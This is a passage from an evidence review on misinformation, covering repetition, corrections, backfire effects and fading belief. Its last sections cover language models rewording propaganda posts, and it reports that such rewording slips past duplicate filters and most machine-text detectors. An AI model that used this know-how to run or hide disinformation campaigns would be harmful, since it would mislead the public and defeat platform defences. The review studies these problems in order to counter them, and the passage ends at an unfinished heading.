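Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme contained the same claim about its benefits one, three, five or seven times. More repetition increased belief in the claim, but it also led readers to suspect an attempt to persuade them. That suspicion lowered their trust in the speaker, which partly offset the increase in belief.

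The effect of repetition depends partly on the question people are asking themselves. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information*, found that repeated statements also seemed more likely to be in use as fake news on social media. Repeated claims feel familiar, and people interpret that familiarity according to context.

According to *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility*, people who hear a false detail repeatedly are more likely to report it later, however many sources it comes from. Hearing a claim from several sources might avoid the suspicion that one insistent speaker arouses, but research on eyewitnesses gives no sign that several sources have an extra effect.

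### Does knowing the truth protect people?

A correction gives people knowledge, such as the fact that there was no bribe. If knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition, a voter who has read the correction can keep seeing the false story without much harm.

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), the psychologist Lisa Fazio and her colleagues reported that repetition raised belief even in statements that participants knew to be false. One such statement is that the leopard is the fastest land animal, which many people would reject if asked directly. Fazio's team used the term "knowledge neglect" for having the right answer in memory but not using it.

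The team compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory for the answer, and only if they find nothing do they guess or rely on how easy the statement feels to process. In the fluency-first model, people call a statement true if it feels easy to process, and search their memory only if it does not. The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better.

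*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. The original knowledge-first model was technically flawed because different combinations of values fitted the data equally well. The new paper fixes this and also takes into account that rejecting a falsehood is harder than confirming a truth. Someone who knows that nocturnal animals sleep by day can match that fact directly to a true statement, but needs a further step to see that it rules out a false one. When the researchers fitted the revised models to data from earlier studies, neither was clearly better.

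Two new experiments with 324 people then used plainly false statements, for which the models' predictions differ most. The fluency-first model predicts that repetition will make even these statements seem truer by the usual amount, while the knowledge-first model predicts that it will make little difference. The results strongly favoured the knowledge-first model.

Studies have found mixed results on whether repetition makes absurd statements more believable. Hassan and Barber cite one in which repetition increased belief even in the claim that the earth is a perfect square, while Ye and colleagues cite others in which it did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. Almost everyone rates such statements at the bottom of the scale, so a slight increase in belief may not change anyone's rating.

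Clear knowledge probably protects people from the effect of repetition when they think of it, but they probably often don't think of it when a statement is plausible. Someone who read a retraction once knows its content much less firmly than they know the shape of the earth, so the voter who has learned that there was no bribe is probably less well protected than participants who faced plainly false statements.

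### Is a repeated claim harder to correct?

The illusory truth experiments cannot by themselves show whether the effect of repetition survives a correction, because most of them contain no correction. Suppose belief in the bribe, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 50 after one reading and 60 after five. A correction might bring both groups down to 20, so that the repetition does no lasting harm. Or it might lower each group by 30 points, leaving them at 20 and 30. Both outcomes are consistent with what is known about repetition and belief.

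Walter and Tukachinsky's comparison of different studies suggested that repeated claims are harder to correct, but testing this directly requires varying repetition within one experiment. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) did this in *Correcting false information in memory*. Participants read a report of an event that contained a false claim and then a retraction. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the claim, the retraction or both to strengthen them. In another, they gave participants an extra mental task during parts of the report, so that they would take in the claim or the retraction less well.

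When participants had learned the claim strongly, a strong retraction reduced its influence more than a weak one did. Even a strong retraction did not remove all of the claim's influence when they had learned it only weakly. Repeating the correction can therefore offset some of the effect of repeating the claim, but a small influence remains. Heavy repetition cannot explain this remaining influence, since it also appeared after weak learning.

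Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024) found in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* that repetition had benefits as well as costs. Younger and older adults read fake news headlines taken from the internet, either once or three times. They then read accurate headlines and had to notice for themselves which ones corrected the fake ones. One to three days later, the researchers tested what participants remembered and how accurate they thought it was.

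If repetition mainly makes a false claim familiar, people should mistake it for the truth more often, especially older adults, who find it harder to recall where they read something. If repetition instead helps people remember the claim when they read the correction, they should notice the conflict and store the two together, making the correction easier to recall later.

People noticed and remembered more corrections for headlines they had seen three times, and they recalled the accurate news better overall. But when they had noticed a correction and later forgotten it, repetition made them more likely to give the false version. Older adults noticed corrections as often as younger adults but remembered fewer of them. The researchers could not randomly assign which corrections people remembered, and the headlines whose corrections they remembered may have been more memorable to begin with.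 The evidence for the overall benefit of repetition is stronger because the researchers controlled how often each headline appeared.

Simply adding the illusory truth effect to the continued influence effect could mislead. Researchers once feared that a correction would backfire if it repeated the false claim, because repetition makes claims more familiar. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* recounts that later studies failed to reproduce this backfire effect. Familiarity can make a false claim seem true, but it also makes it easier to connect the claim with its correction.

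None of these experiments shows how repetition affects a belief echo. Ecker and colleagues' 2011 experiments tested memory and reasoning, and Kemp and colleagues tested memory and judgements of accuracy. Neither group tested whether a voter who accepts that there was no bribe likes the candidate less after reading the story five times than after reading it once. Kemp and colleagues also compared only one exposure with three, and tested people within three days. They expect people to forget more corrections as time passes. If so, repetition that helped at first could later do more harm than good.

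## Which corrections work, and do they last?

Corrections usually lower belief in a false claim and very rarely raise it. In most studies, between two fifths and two thirds of the benefit remains after a week or two, and forgetting seems to be the main reason for the loss. Repeating the false claim in the correction does not appear to do harm. Few refinements have proved better than a plain correction.

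### Can a correction backfire?

The fear that corrections backfire comes largely from experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. In one, 130 students at an American university read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war and spoke of a risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the story also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had held such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

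Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who saw no correction agreed with the false claim, compared with 64 percent of those who saw one. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22 to 13 percent with the correction. One explanation is that the correction threatened the conservatives' political views, so they thought of arguments against it and became more convinced of the claim. Researchers call this a worldview backfire effect.

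The evidence was fragile from the start because only 33 of the students were conservatives, so a handful of different answers would have removed the difference. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment a few months later with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. They also tested corrections of two other claims. Correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives, whose agreement with the claim rose from 36 to 67 percent. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research had no detectable effect on liberals.

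Larger studies have mostly failed to find that corrections backfire. Coppock and colleagues describe earlier research by two of their team, in which corrections made beliefs more accurate on more than 96 percent of 63 issues and backfired on none. The team also ran its own experiments during the 2020 US election campaign, testing some claims on two samples. Fact-checks detectably lowered belief in 20 of 24 tests, and no test showed an increase.

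In 2020, Democrats changed their beliefs more than Republicans did when a fact-check contradicted a claim that suited Democrats. If worldview backfire were common, people should resist such corrections most strongly when the claim suits their own party. One of the claims was that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents. According to the appendix by Coppock, Gross and colleagues, the fact-check lowered belief in this claim by 34 points out of 100 among Democrats and by 5 among Republicans. Democrats clearly did not resist the correction, although their belief may have fallen further because it was higher to begin with.

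*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports an experiment on another subject where backfire might seem likely, the fairness of American elections. Just before the 2024 election, researchers gave some of 871 Republicans accurate information about election integrity and the others general political information. The accurate information raised trust in elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. Highly engaged participants responded about as strongly as everyone else.

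In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that later research and media coverage overgeneralized his earlier finding of a backfire effect. In his view, corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, so something else must explain why political falsehoods survive.

### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

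Many people have no settled opinion about the claims in these experiments. Someone who has never wondered whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, contains meat might rate that claim 3 out of 10 today and 6 in three weeks. If they read a correction in between, the rise looks like a backfire effect even though the correction did not cause it.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters. In two experiments, 388 and 532 Americans rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then did so again three weeks later. About half of each group read corrections right after their first ratings. For each claim, the researchers counted the people whose belief had risen by at least two points.

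In the first experiment, an average of 12.7 percent of corrected participants showed such a rise, compared with 24.0 percent of those who read no correction. The second experiment produced the same pattern. Corrections did not make such a rise detectably more common for any claim in either experiment.

The share of corrected participants whose belief rose still varied widely between claims, from about 5 to 32 percent in the first experiment. The less consistently uncorrected participants rated a claim on the two occasions, the more often corrected participants' belief in it rose, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73. Belief also rose more often for claims that fewer people had heard before, and this link was even stronger in the second experiment, at −0.82. But people rated unfamiliar claims less consistently, and familiarity predicted little more once the researchers accounted for consistency.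 Belief was no more likely to rise for claims that people considered important or believed strongly, although the worldview account predicts more frequent rises for strongly believed claims.

The researchers' earlier review of 31 studies fits this explanation. In those studies, 81 percent of the backfire effects appeared where researchers measured belief with a single question, which is usually less reliable than using several.

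Random changes in people's answers should affect corrected and uncorrected groups equally, so they do not produce a backfire effect on average. But they make results for small subgroups erratic, and a researcher who checks enough subgroups will probably find one in which belief rose. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for the 2010 results, though not a proven one. The 2022 experiments did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists, who might react differently.

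### Does repeating a myth in its correction strengthen it?

Another worry is that correcting a false claim makes it more familiar. A fact-checker who says that a vaccine does not alter people's DNA has to mention vaccines and altered DNA together. If readers later remember the link but forget the "not", the correction could spread the myth. Researchers call this a familiarity backfire effect, and it would come from the same feeling of ease that may cause the illusory truth effect.

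Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that the evidence researchers cite most often for corrections backfiring is an unpublished paper from 2007. In it, people who read a leaflet of myths and facts about vaccines viewed vaccines less favourably than people who had not read it. Later experiments have found little sign of such an effect.

A backfire effect seems most likely with claims that people have never heard, because all of their familiarity with the claim then comes from the correction. Ecker and others tested new claims and found a small backfire effect in one experiment, but people who saw a correction generally believed the claims no more than people who saw neither claim nor correction. In the 2022 experiments, the Marmite claim was the only one that corrected participants believed more after three weeks than other participants did on first seeing it. This happened in just one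 of the two experiments, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims tested.

Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tested whether an explicit reminder of the false claim helps. They tracked the eye movements of 74 students who read twelve short news stories, each in two parts. In one, the first part said that someone had deliberately lit a bushfire. The second part came in three versions:

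- one gave further details and did not correct the cause;
- one said that lightning had started the fire, without mentioning arson;
- one reminded readers of the report of arson, said that the authorities had ruled it out, and then gave lightning as the cause.

After every four stories, the students recalled the causes and answered questions that tested their reasoning, such as whether it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire. A higher reliance score means their answers fitted the false cause better.

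| Second part of the story | Reliance on false cause (0–1) | Recalled false cause | Recalled true cause | Recalled that the account had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 73% | – | – |
| True cause only | 0.55 | 53% | 65% | 32% |
| Reminder and true cause | 0.49 | 65% | 77% | 53% |

The reminder made students more likely to remember the false cause but less likely to rely on it. The familiarity account predicts the opposite, but the result fits Kemp and colleagues' earlier finding that people remember a correction better if they notice what it contradicts. The eye movements suggest that the reminder also made the text easier to follow. It added about 14 words to the passage and about three seconds to the reading time, but students read faster, at 219 words per minute instead of 210.

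However, the version with the reminder was the only one that explicitly ruled out arson. Readers who saw only the lightning explanation had to work out that it contradicted the earlier report. The extra benefit of 0.06 may therefore come from the explicit denial, the reminder or both. Wong and colleagues also did not include a group that never saw the claim, so we cannot tell from a score of 0.49 how much of the claim's influence remained. For example, one question asked whether the government should spend more on preventing arson, and people could easily agree without having read about any fire.

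### How far do beliefs drift back?

Most experiments test people within minutes of a correction, but Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues followed 612 Americans for a month in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. Participants rated their belief in 16 false and 16 true statements, such as the false claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. Two thirds of them then learned which statements were false and why. They rated their belief again immediately afterward and a month later, each time also reporting whether the researchers had presented each statement as true or false.

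The researchers measured how far each person's belief returned:

belief regression = (rating after a month − rating right after correction) ÷ (rating before correction − rating right after correction)

If someone rates the mercury claim 6 before the correction, 1 right after it and 3 a month later, their score is (3 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. This means two fifths of the correction's benefit has been lost. A score of 0 means the whole benefit lasted, and 1 means belief returned to its starting point.

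About 78 percent of corrected participants scored between 0 and 1, meaning that their belief in the false claims had partly returned after a month. Another 12 percent believed the claims even less than they had right after the correction, and 10 percent believed them more than they had at the start. When the researchers compared true and false statements that had started at similar distances from the ends of the scale, the false ones had an average score of 0.49, so belief in them had returned about halfway to its starting level. The true ones scored 0.37, so they had also lost some of their gain in belief.

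The next table shows how often corrected participants believed a false statement and what they thought the researchers had told them about it. The figures are percentages of all these participants' ratings of false statements.

| What believers remembered | Right after correction | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| That the statement was presented as false | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Unsure | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| That the statement was presented as true | 4.1 | 15.6 |
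| All who believed the statement | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Belief in the corrected statements more than doubled over the month. Almost three quarters of the increase came from people who wrongly thought they had learned that the statement was true, and most of the rest came from people who were unsure. People who made this mistake after a month had usually known the right answer on the first day. The share of ratings in which people remembered the correction but rejected it did not grow, so corrections apparently did not become less convincing to people who remembered them.

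This is strong evidence that memory and belief fade together, but less clear evidence that forgetting causes belief to return. A person who has come to believe the mercury claim again may guess that the researchers presented it as true, so memory and belief would agree even if belief had changed first. Reminding a random half of the participants of the corrections would test cause and effect better. The study also probably underestimates everyday forgetting, because participants had to rate how surprising each correction was and so read it with some care.

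Unlike earlier research, this study found no link between age and belief regression, but only four participants were over 65.

### Do fact-checks last in a real campaign?

The 2020 election experiments offer another way to look at fading because they compared corrected participants with people who were shown neither the claim nor the fact-check in the study. On average, the fact-checks lowered belief by more than the false claims had raised it, so corrected participants believed the claims about 6 points less than the comparison group did.

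That was possible because the claims were already circulating. Some people in the comparison group had probably heard them elsewhere, and others may have found them plausible when they first saw them. The fact-check gave corrected participants knowledge that the comparison group lacked.

At least a week later, 66 percent of this advantage remained, or about 4 points. In a longer follow-up with six of the claims, 50 percent remained after more than two weeks. As the advantage faded, corrected participants moved back towards people who had seen neither message, not towards people who had seen only the false claim. Coppock and colleagues could not follow people who had seen only a false claim because, for ethical reasons, they showed those participants the fact-check at the end of the first session.

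The average covers large differences between claims, with fact-checks lowering belief by about 3 to 21 points. False posts saying that voting machines could not read certain pens raised belief by 12 points, and the fact-check lowered it by 11, nearly cancelling the increase. The claim that Trump had held a Bible upside down raised belief by only 5 points, but its fact-check lowered belief by 21.

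In other follow-ups, the effect faded somewhat faster. Coppock and colleagues cite a study in three countries in which 40 percent of the effect of fact-checks remained after two weeks, and one on COVID-19 in ten countries in which 39 percent did. Another study of COVID-19 claims found no lasting effect in the United States or Britain. Among the Republicans in the 2024 study, by contrast, the increase in trust remained two weeks later, after the election. That study gave people information about a broad subject instead of correcting one rumour, which may have made the message easier to remember.

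All these results concern belief. A voter who forgets that the newspaper withdrew the bribery story may believe it again and so dislike the candidate more, but this would not be a belief echo, because the voter would once again believe the story.

### Which additions make a correction stronger?

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve a plain retraction. The table shows how each is meant to work and whether anyone has compared people who received it with people who never saw the false claim.

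| Addition | How it should help | Comparison with never-exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative cause | Fills the gap that the false claim leaves | Yes, for reasoning |
| Detailed refutation | Gives evidence that people can remember | Yes, for belief and feelings |
| Explanation of the falsehood's origin | Removes a reason to trust the first report | Yes, for feelings and choices |
| Credible retractor | Makes the correction easier to accept | Yes, for reasoning |
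| Repeated correction | Strengthens memory of the correction | Yes, for reasoning |
| Reminder of the false claim | Helps readers notice the contradiction | Not in the 2026 study |
| Inoculation beforehand | Makes people more alert to false claims | Yes, for reasoning |

Giving an alternative cause is one of the best-supported corrections. In the bushfire experiment, stating the true cause alone lowered reliance on the false one from 0.70 to 0.55, most of the benefit of the fuller correction. *Vaccination against misinformation* reviews research in which an alternative combined with an advance warning worked better than either alone. Neither eliminated the false claim's influence, however, and in some experiments an alternative made no difference. Often there is no alternative to give. If a builder paid the candidate only to return a loan, a correction can say so, but if no money changed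 hands, there is no other event to replace the bribe.

Detailed refutations clearly reduce belief in false claims, but it is uncertain how much the detail helps. The corrections in the 2022 experiments averaged 60 words. Each repeated the claim, said it was false, and added two or three sentences of explanation with a reputable source. The benefit was large and fairly durable. Three weeks later, corrected participants believed the claims about 1.2 standard deviations less than uncorrected participants had when they first saw them. But no participants received only a bare "This is false", so a shorter correction might have worked as well.

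In the 2020 experiments, the kinds of people who spent longer reading the fact-checks also learned more from them. This suggests that attention matters, but it doesn't show that longer fact-checks work better. The readers who need a fact-check may stop reading if it is too long.

Explaining where a falsehood came from has so far added little to a plain correction. In the warehouse fire experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers, uncorrected participants mentioned the false cause about 2.9 times as often as those who read a plain correction. The ratio was 3.3 when corrected participants also read that the false claim was an honest mistake and 2.8 when they read that it was a lie, but the differences between these three ratios could easily be due to chance.

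The choice of story affected the results far more than the wording of the correction. Their second experiment added a report of a van crash that first blamed a drunk driver. Among people who read a plain correction, 65 percent of those given the fire story acknowledged the correction but still used the false cause at least once, compared with 22 percent of those given the crash story. These percentages are rough, with about 20 people per group, but the gap is a reason not to judge any form of correction from a single story.

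Neither of these experiments included a group that never saw the false claim. The study of 27 fictional candidates did, and its refutations explained how each false accusation arose, yet candidates still lost some support. It had no plain refutations for comparison, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped. It is also one of the few tests of these additions to measure how much people liked the accused. Most of the evidence is about belief or reasoning, so a correction that works well on those measures may still leave a belief echo.

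### Credible sources, repetition and inoculation

*Vaccination against misinformation* tested credible retractors and inoculation together. Inoculation, or prebunking, warns people about false claims in advance and shows how such claims mislead. The researchers gave 137 people, most of them students, six short stories. In one, a footballer was suspected of doping, and either the director of an anti-doping committee, the player's manager or a popular sports commentator later said he was not involved. The director had access to the facts and no obvious reason to lie. The manager had access but an interest in the outcome, while the commentator seemed well-meaning but had no special access.

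Half the participants first received an inoculation. They read a warning, then a made-up story about a food additive that was said to be harmful but turned out to be safe. They also learned how far the story had misled them, and read examples and explanations of false information.

Without inoculation, retractions from all three sources slightly reduced reliance on the false claim, and none worked detectably better than the others. People still relied on the claim far more than when the story never mentioned it. Among inoculated participants, the director's retraction reduced reliance to a level not detectably different from that in stories without the claim. The commentator's retraction also worked better than it had without inoculation, but the manager's no longer had a detectable effect.

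A credible retractor may therefore matter mainly when people pay attention to who is speaking. This agrees with Hey and colleagues' finding that credibility counted when readers knew about it as they read. The claim's influence seemed to disappear, but the experiment was too small to detect small effects reliably, and participants answered soon after the researchers had warned them not to be misled. Inoculated people also gave fewer answers that matched the false claim when the story never mentioned it, so the procedure seems to have made them more guarded in general.

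It is also unclear whether inoculation works better than correction after the fact. In an experiment by Tay and colleagues on false claims about fair trade, cited in the same paper, both approaches reduced the claims' influence, but correction worked better. Some other studies have found that inoculation against persuasion can last for weeks or months, but not all studies have found this.

Repeating a correction has a narrower benefit. Ecker and colleagues found in 2011 that it can offset some of the effect of repeating the false claim. But if people have seen the claim only once, a second retraction has no measurable additional effect when they are tested the same day. The month-long study found that people forget corrections, which is another reason to repeat them. Swire-Thompson and colleagues recommend repetition for this purpose but did not test it.

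### What should a fact-checker do?

None of these researchers timed fact-checkers, so the costs here are a judgement based on what each task involves.

Once a claim is spreading, fact-checkers should not hold back a correction for fear that it will backfire. If hardly anyone has heard the claim, leaving it alone saves the work of a fact-check and probably loses little. People who read a correction without having seen the false claim showed no detectable benefit after a week, and a public denial can introduce people to an accusation.

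The correction should name the false claim, state plainly that it is false and give the main evidence. In the experiments, about 60 words were enough. The reminder takes one sentence, or perhaps a minute of writing. Checking the claim is most of the work, and the fact-checker has to do that anyway.

If the fact-check has already found the true explanation, adding it takes another sentence or two. If not, finding one can take days and may be impossible, so the correction should be published first and the explanation added later. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well as time passes. Tracing who started a rumour can take just as long and has not been shown to make readers' beliefs more accurate, so it should rarely delay publication.

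Getting a quotation from an independent person with direct access to the facts may take a phone call or two. The evidence that such a quotation helps is mixed, but it is more promising than a denial from the accused person's own staff.

Republishing a correction takes minutes if the facts have not changed. It probably works best whenever the claim resurfaces and again within a few weeks, before most of the first correction's benefit has gone. Inoculation takes the most planning, since the material has to be written and read before the false claim arrives. It makes most sense for claims that return predictably, such as rumours about voting machines before an election.

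## Does machine paraphrasing make repeated falsehoods more effective?

There is little evidence so far that people believe a repeated falsehood more when a language model rewords it each time. Rewording does help propagandists in other ways, because reworded posts are harder to filter and people may be more willing to share them than copied posts. The main experiment did not test whether reworded claims are harder to correct.

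### Why rewording might matter

The easiest way to spread the bribery story through fifty fake accounts is to write one post and publish it fifty times. But Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* that readers may recognise identical posts as a campaign and resist it, and that platforms can search for duplicates. X, formerly Twitter, once announced that it would suppress low-quality posts with similar or duplicate content.

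If a language model rewords the post for each account, the posts seem to come from fifty people who each heard about the bribe. In laboratory studies, repeating the gist of a claim in different words increases belief, so the claim should still benefit from familiarity. Fifty independent witnesses would also be stronger evidence than one witness quoted fifty times, so readers who don't realize the independence is fake may have a better reason to believe the claim.

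*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) predicts that groups of AI-run accounts will create a "synthetic consensus" with far more sophistication than older automated accounts that copy messages. This prediction is based on argument rather than an experiment. Research on eyewitnesses gives some reason for doubt, because hearing a false detail from several sources had no more effect than hearing it the same number of times from one source.

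Propagandists could always reword their messages by hand, but that took a lot of work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency who published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of their campaign around the 2016 US election. A language model can reword a short post a thousand times with almost no labour.

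### An experiment with two real campaigns

Dash and colleagues took their material from two campaigns on Twitter in 2020. #StopTheSteal promoted the false claim that the US presidential election had been stolen. #Plandemic promoted a video claiming that a group of elites was using the coronavirus and a possible vaccine to gain money and power. The researchers searched nearly 700,000 tweets for groups of posts with almost the same text and found about 26,000 tweets that belonged to copying campaigns.

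They then had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reword the copied posts. They told it to keep the meaning, hashtags and approximate length but change the order and as many words as possible. One original post said that the vaccine was more dangerous than the virus and listed thrombosis among the vaccine's supposed effects. The new versions made the same claim but replaced "thrombosis" with "blood clots" and ended with a different warning.

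To check the result, the researchers measured lexical diversity, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. For example, two copies of "The candidate took a bribe from a builder" contain 16 words, 7 of them different, so their diversity is 7/16, or 0.44. Replacing the second copy with "A property developer paid the politician for a favour" raises the figure to 13/17, or 0.76. In the experiment, rewording raised lexical diversity by 44 percent on average and lowered similarity of meaning by about 7 percent.

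The participants, 1,200 American adults, read ten posts on one page for each campaign. In one group, seven of the ten repeated the campaign's message word for word, and in another, seven repeated it in different words. A control group saw other posts. Participants then immediately rated how true three claims were: one exact post, the campaign's broad claim and a related claim. They also estimated how many people agreed with the broad claim and said how likely they were to share a post.

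The table shows the average differences between the groups. Belief is on a six-point scale.

| Outcome | Reworded minus control | Copied minus control | Reworded minus copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in one exact post | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Belief in the broad claim | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| Belief in a related claim | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Perceived consensus | 1.73* | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| Willingness to share | −0.06 | −0.19* | 0.08 |

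*Statistically distinguishable from zero.

The last column is not always the difference between the first two, because for the exact post and for sharing, the researchers compared each group with control participants who rated the same kind of post.

### Belief and perceived consensus

Neither copying nor rewording the claims detectably raised belief in any of the three, and rewording had no detectable advantage over copying. The confidence interval for rewording's advantage on the exact post runs from −0.02 to 0.24 points. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, a single exposure raised belief in trivia by 0.5 to 0.6 points on a six-point scale, so a large advantage for rewording is unlikely, at least under the conditions tested here.

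The conditions may have hidden some of the effect of repetition. Many participants had probably made up their minds about these claims years earlier, and average belief was low, between 2.5 and 2.9. Participants also rated only claims related to the posts they had just read. The usual experiment mixes old statements with new ones, and familiarity influences judgement most when some statements feel easier to process than others.

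Dash and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound, because real campaigns can last for months and repetition works better when it is spread out. But their experiment was also much more concentrated than a real campaign, since few people see a feed in which seven of ten posts make the same claim. It is therefore hard to say which would have the larger effect.

Reworded posts made people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's broad claim. The increase over the control group was 1.7 points, or roughly 0.16 standard deviations. For copied posts, the increase was 1.2 points and not statistically significant. The difference between reworded and copied posts was only 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.0, so these results do not show that rewording creates a stronger impression of consensus than copying does.

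Dash and colleagues cite earlier research by Pillai and Fazio that makes the similarity less surprising. In that research, perceived consensus rose by similar amounts whether one source repeated a claim verbatim or several sources expressed it in different words. In the campaign experiment, both kinds of post had the same number of apparent sources, so only the wording could make those sources seem independent.

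Rewording also did not hide the attempt to persuade. When asked whether the posts' authors were trying to convince them, participants gave average ratings of 5.20 out of 6 for reworded posts and 5.14 for copied ones. With so many posts making the same point, the purpose was probably obvious in both groups. A campaign that placed one reworded post among fifty unrelated ones might be much harder to notice.

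When asked what they remembered, some people in the group shown copied messages said only that the messages had been copied and pasted. This partly explains why that group seemed to remember the claims less well.

### Sharing and political party

People who saw copied posts were less willing to share the campaign's message than the control group, perhaps because the message seemed stale or manipulative. Reworded posts produced no detectable drop. The direct comparison between copied and reworded posts was again inconclusive, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. If the difference is real, it could matter more outside the experiment, where people decide whether to share each post they see. Every share can give new readers their first exposure to the message, and the first exposure increases belief the most.

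The results also differed by party and by knowledge of the campaign's topic, though the researchers did not plan either analysis in advance. Compared with the control group, reworded posts raised belief in the exact post by 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, and perceived consensus by 3.4 points more. Perceived consensus also rose more among people who knew less about the topic.

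These findings need a new experiment to confirm them. For every outcome, Dash and colleagues tested whether party and familiarity changed the effects, but they reported only the significant results. With two dozen or more such tests, one or two would probably be significant by chance. The interval for the difference in belief, from 0.005 to 0.60, barely excludes zero.

Even if the difference is real, party may not be its cause. Republicans in the control group already believed the posts much more than Democrats did (3.9 versus 2.0), and repetition has more effect on claims people are unsure of than on claims they firmly reject. A better test would include false claims that Democrats find equally plausible.

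The experiment did not measure belief echoes or any other effect that remains after correction. Participants read a refutation of each false claim at the end, but the researchers did not ask them about the claims afterwards.

### Can software find the reworded posts?

Dash and colleagues also tested five programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. The table shows how many #StopTheSteal posts of each kind the programs classified correctly.

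| Detector | Copied human posts | AI-reworded posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 49% | 53% | 51% |
| MAGE | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| RoBERTa-MPU | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| PPL | 97% | 30% | 64% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 64% | 45% | 55% |

Guessing would give an average of 50 percent. RoBERTa-MPU almost never flagged a human-written post but missed 95 percent of the reworded posts. MAGE found the most reworded posts, but it also wrongly flagged half of the human-written ones. A platform that relied on it would remove posts by many real people.

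Some detectors look for text that a language model can easily predict, since machine writing is usually more predictable than human writing. This method did not work here because the reworded and original posts were almost equally predictable. The reworded posts were also short, and each closely followed a human original.

However, a platform can find a campaign without knowing who wrote each post. Rewording barely changed the meaning of the posts, so software that compares meanings could still group many of them. But real people who agree with each other also write posts with similar meanings. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends checking where accounts' material comes from and whether their apparent identities are consistent, instead of relying only on similar text or frequent posting. It also expects campaigns that combine people and AI to be more common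 than fully automated ones, which would make the accounts harder to tell from ordinary users.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when DC Weekly, a site run by a Russian influence campaign, moved from copying text to rewriting it. The site looked like an American news outlet, but its journalists were fictional. It helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress.

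Alongside these inventions, the site published mostly ordinary news and opinion, which made it look genuine. Until September 2023, the operators copied these ordinary articles almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. On 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The change is easy to date because the model's notes about its instructions sometimes appeared in the published text. One note described a critical tone towards US support for the war in Ukraine.

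The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. The researchers chose that period for comparison because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, so AI may not account for all of the growth.

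Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a broader range of topics. Their main measure, the average entropy of the site's articles, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. An article's entropy is zero when it is entirely about one topic and increases as its content spreads over several. The rise shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but it doesn't establish that the site as a whole covered more, because a site with single-topic articles on dozens of subjects would still score zero. The wider choice of sources is more direct evidence that the site's coverage broadened.

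A separate analysis used a language model to score how strongly articles matched certain topics. Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news. The score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The increases for guns and crime remained when the researchers accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. It is unclear whether the operators wanted this mix of topics or it was a side effect of the new method.

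The researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested how they affected 880 American adults. Articles from both periods clearly increased agreement with their main argument. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so, and people found the site equally credible in both periods.

The survey therefore suggests that the operators could publish more without losing persuasiveness. It does not isolate the effect of rewriting, because the articles from the two periods came from different sources and covered different events. A stricter test would show some people an original article and others its AI version. The study also covers only one campaign, and Wack says in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) that the results do not apply to campaigns in other contexts.

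### Do people believe AI-written news more than human-written news?

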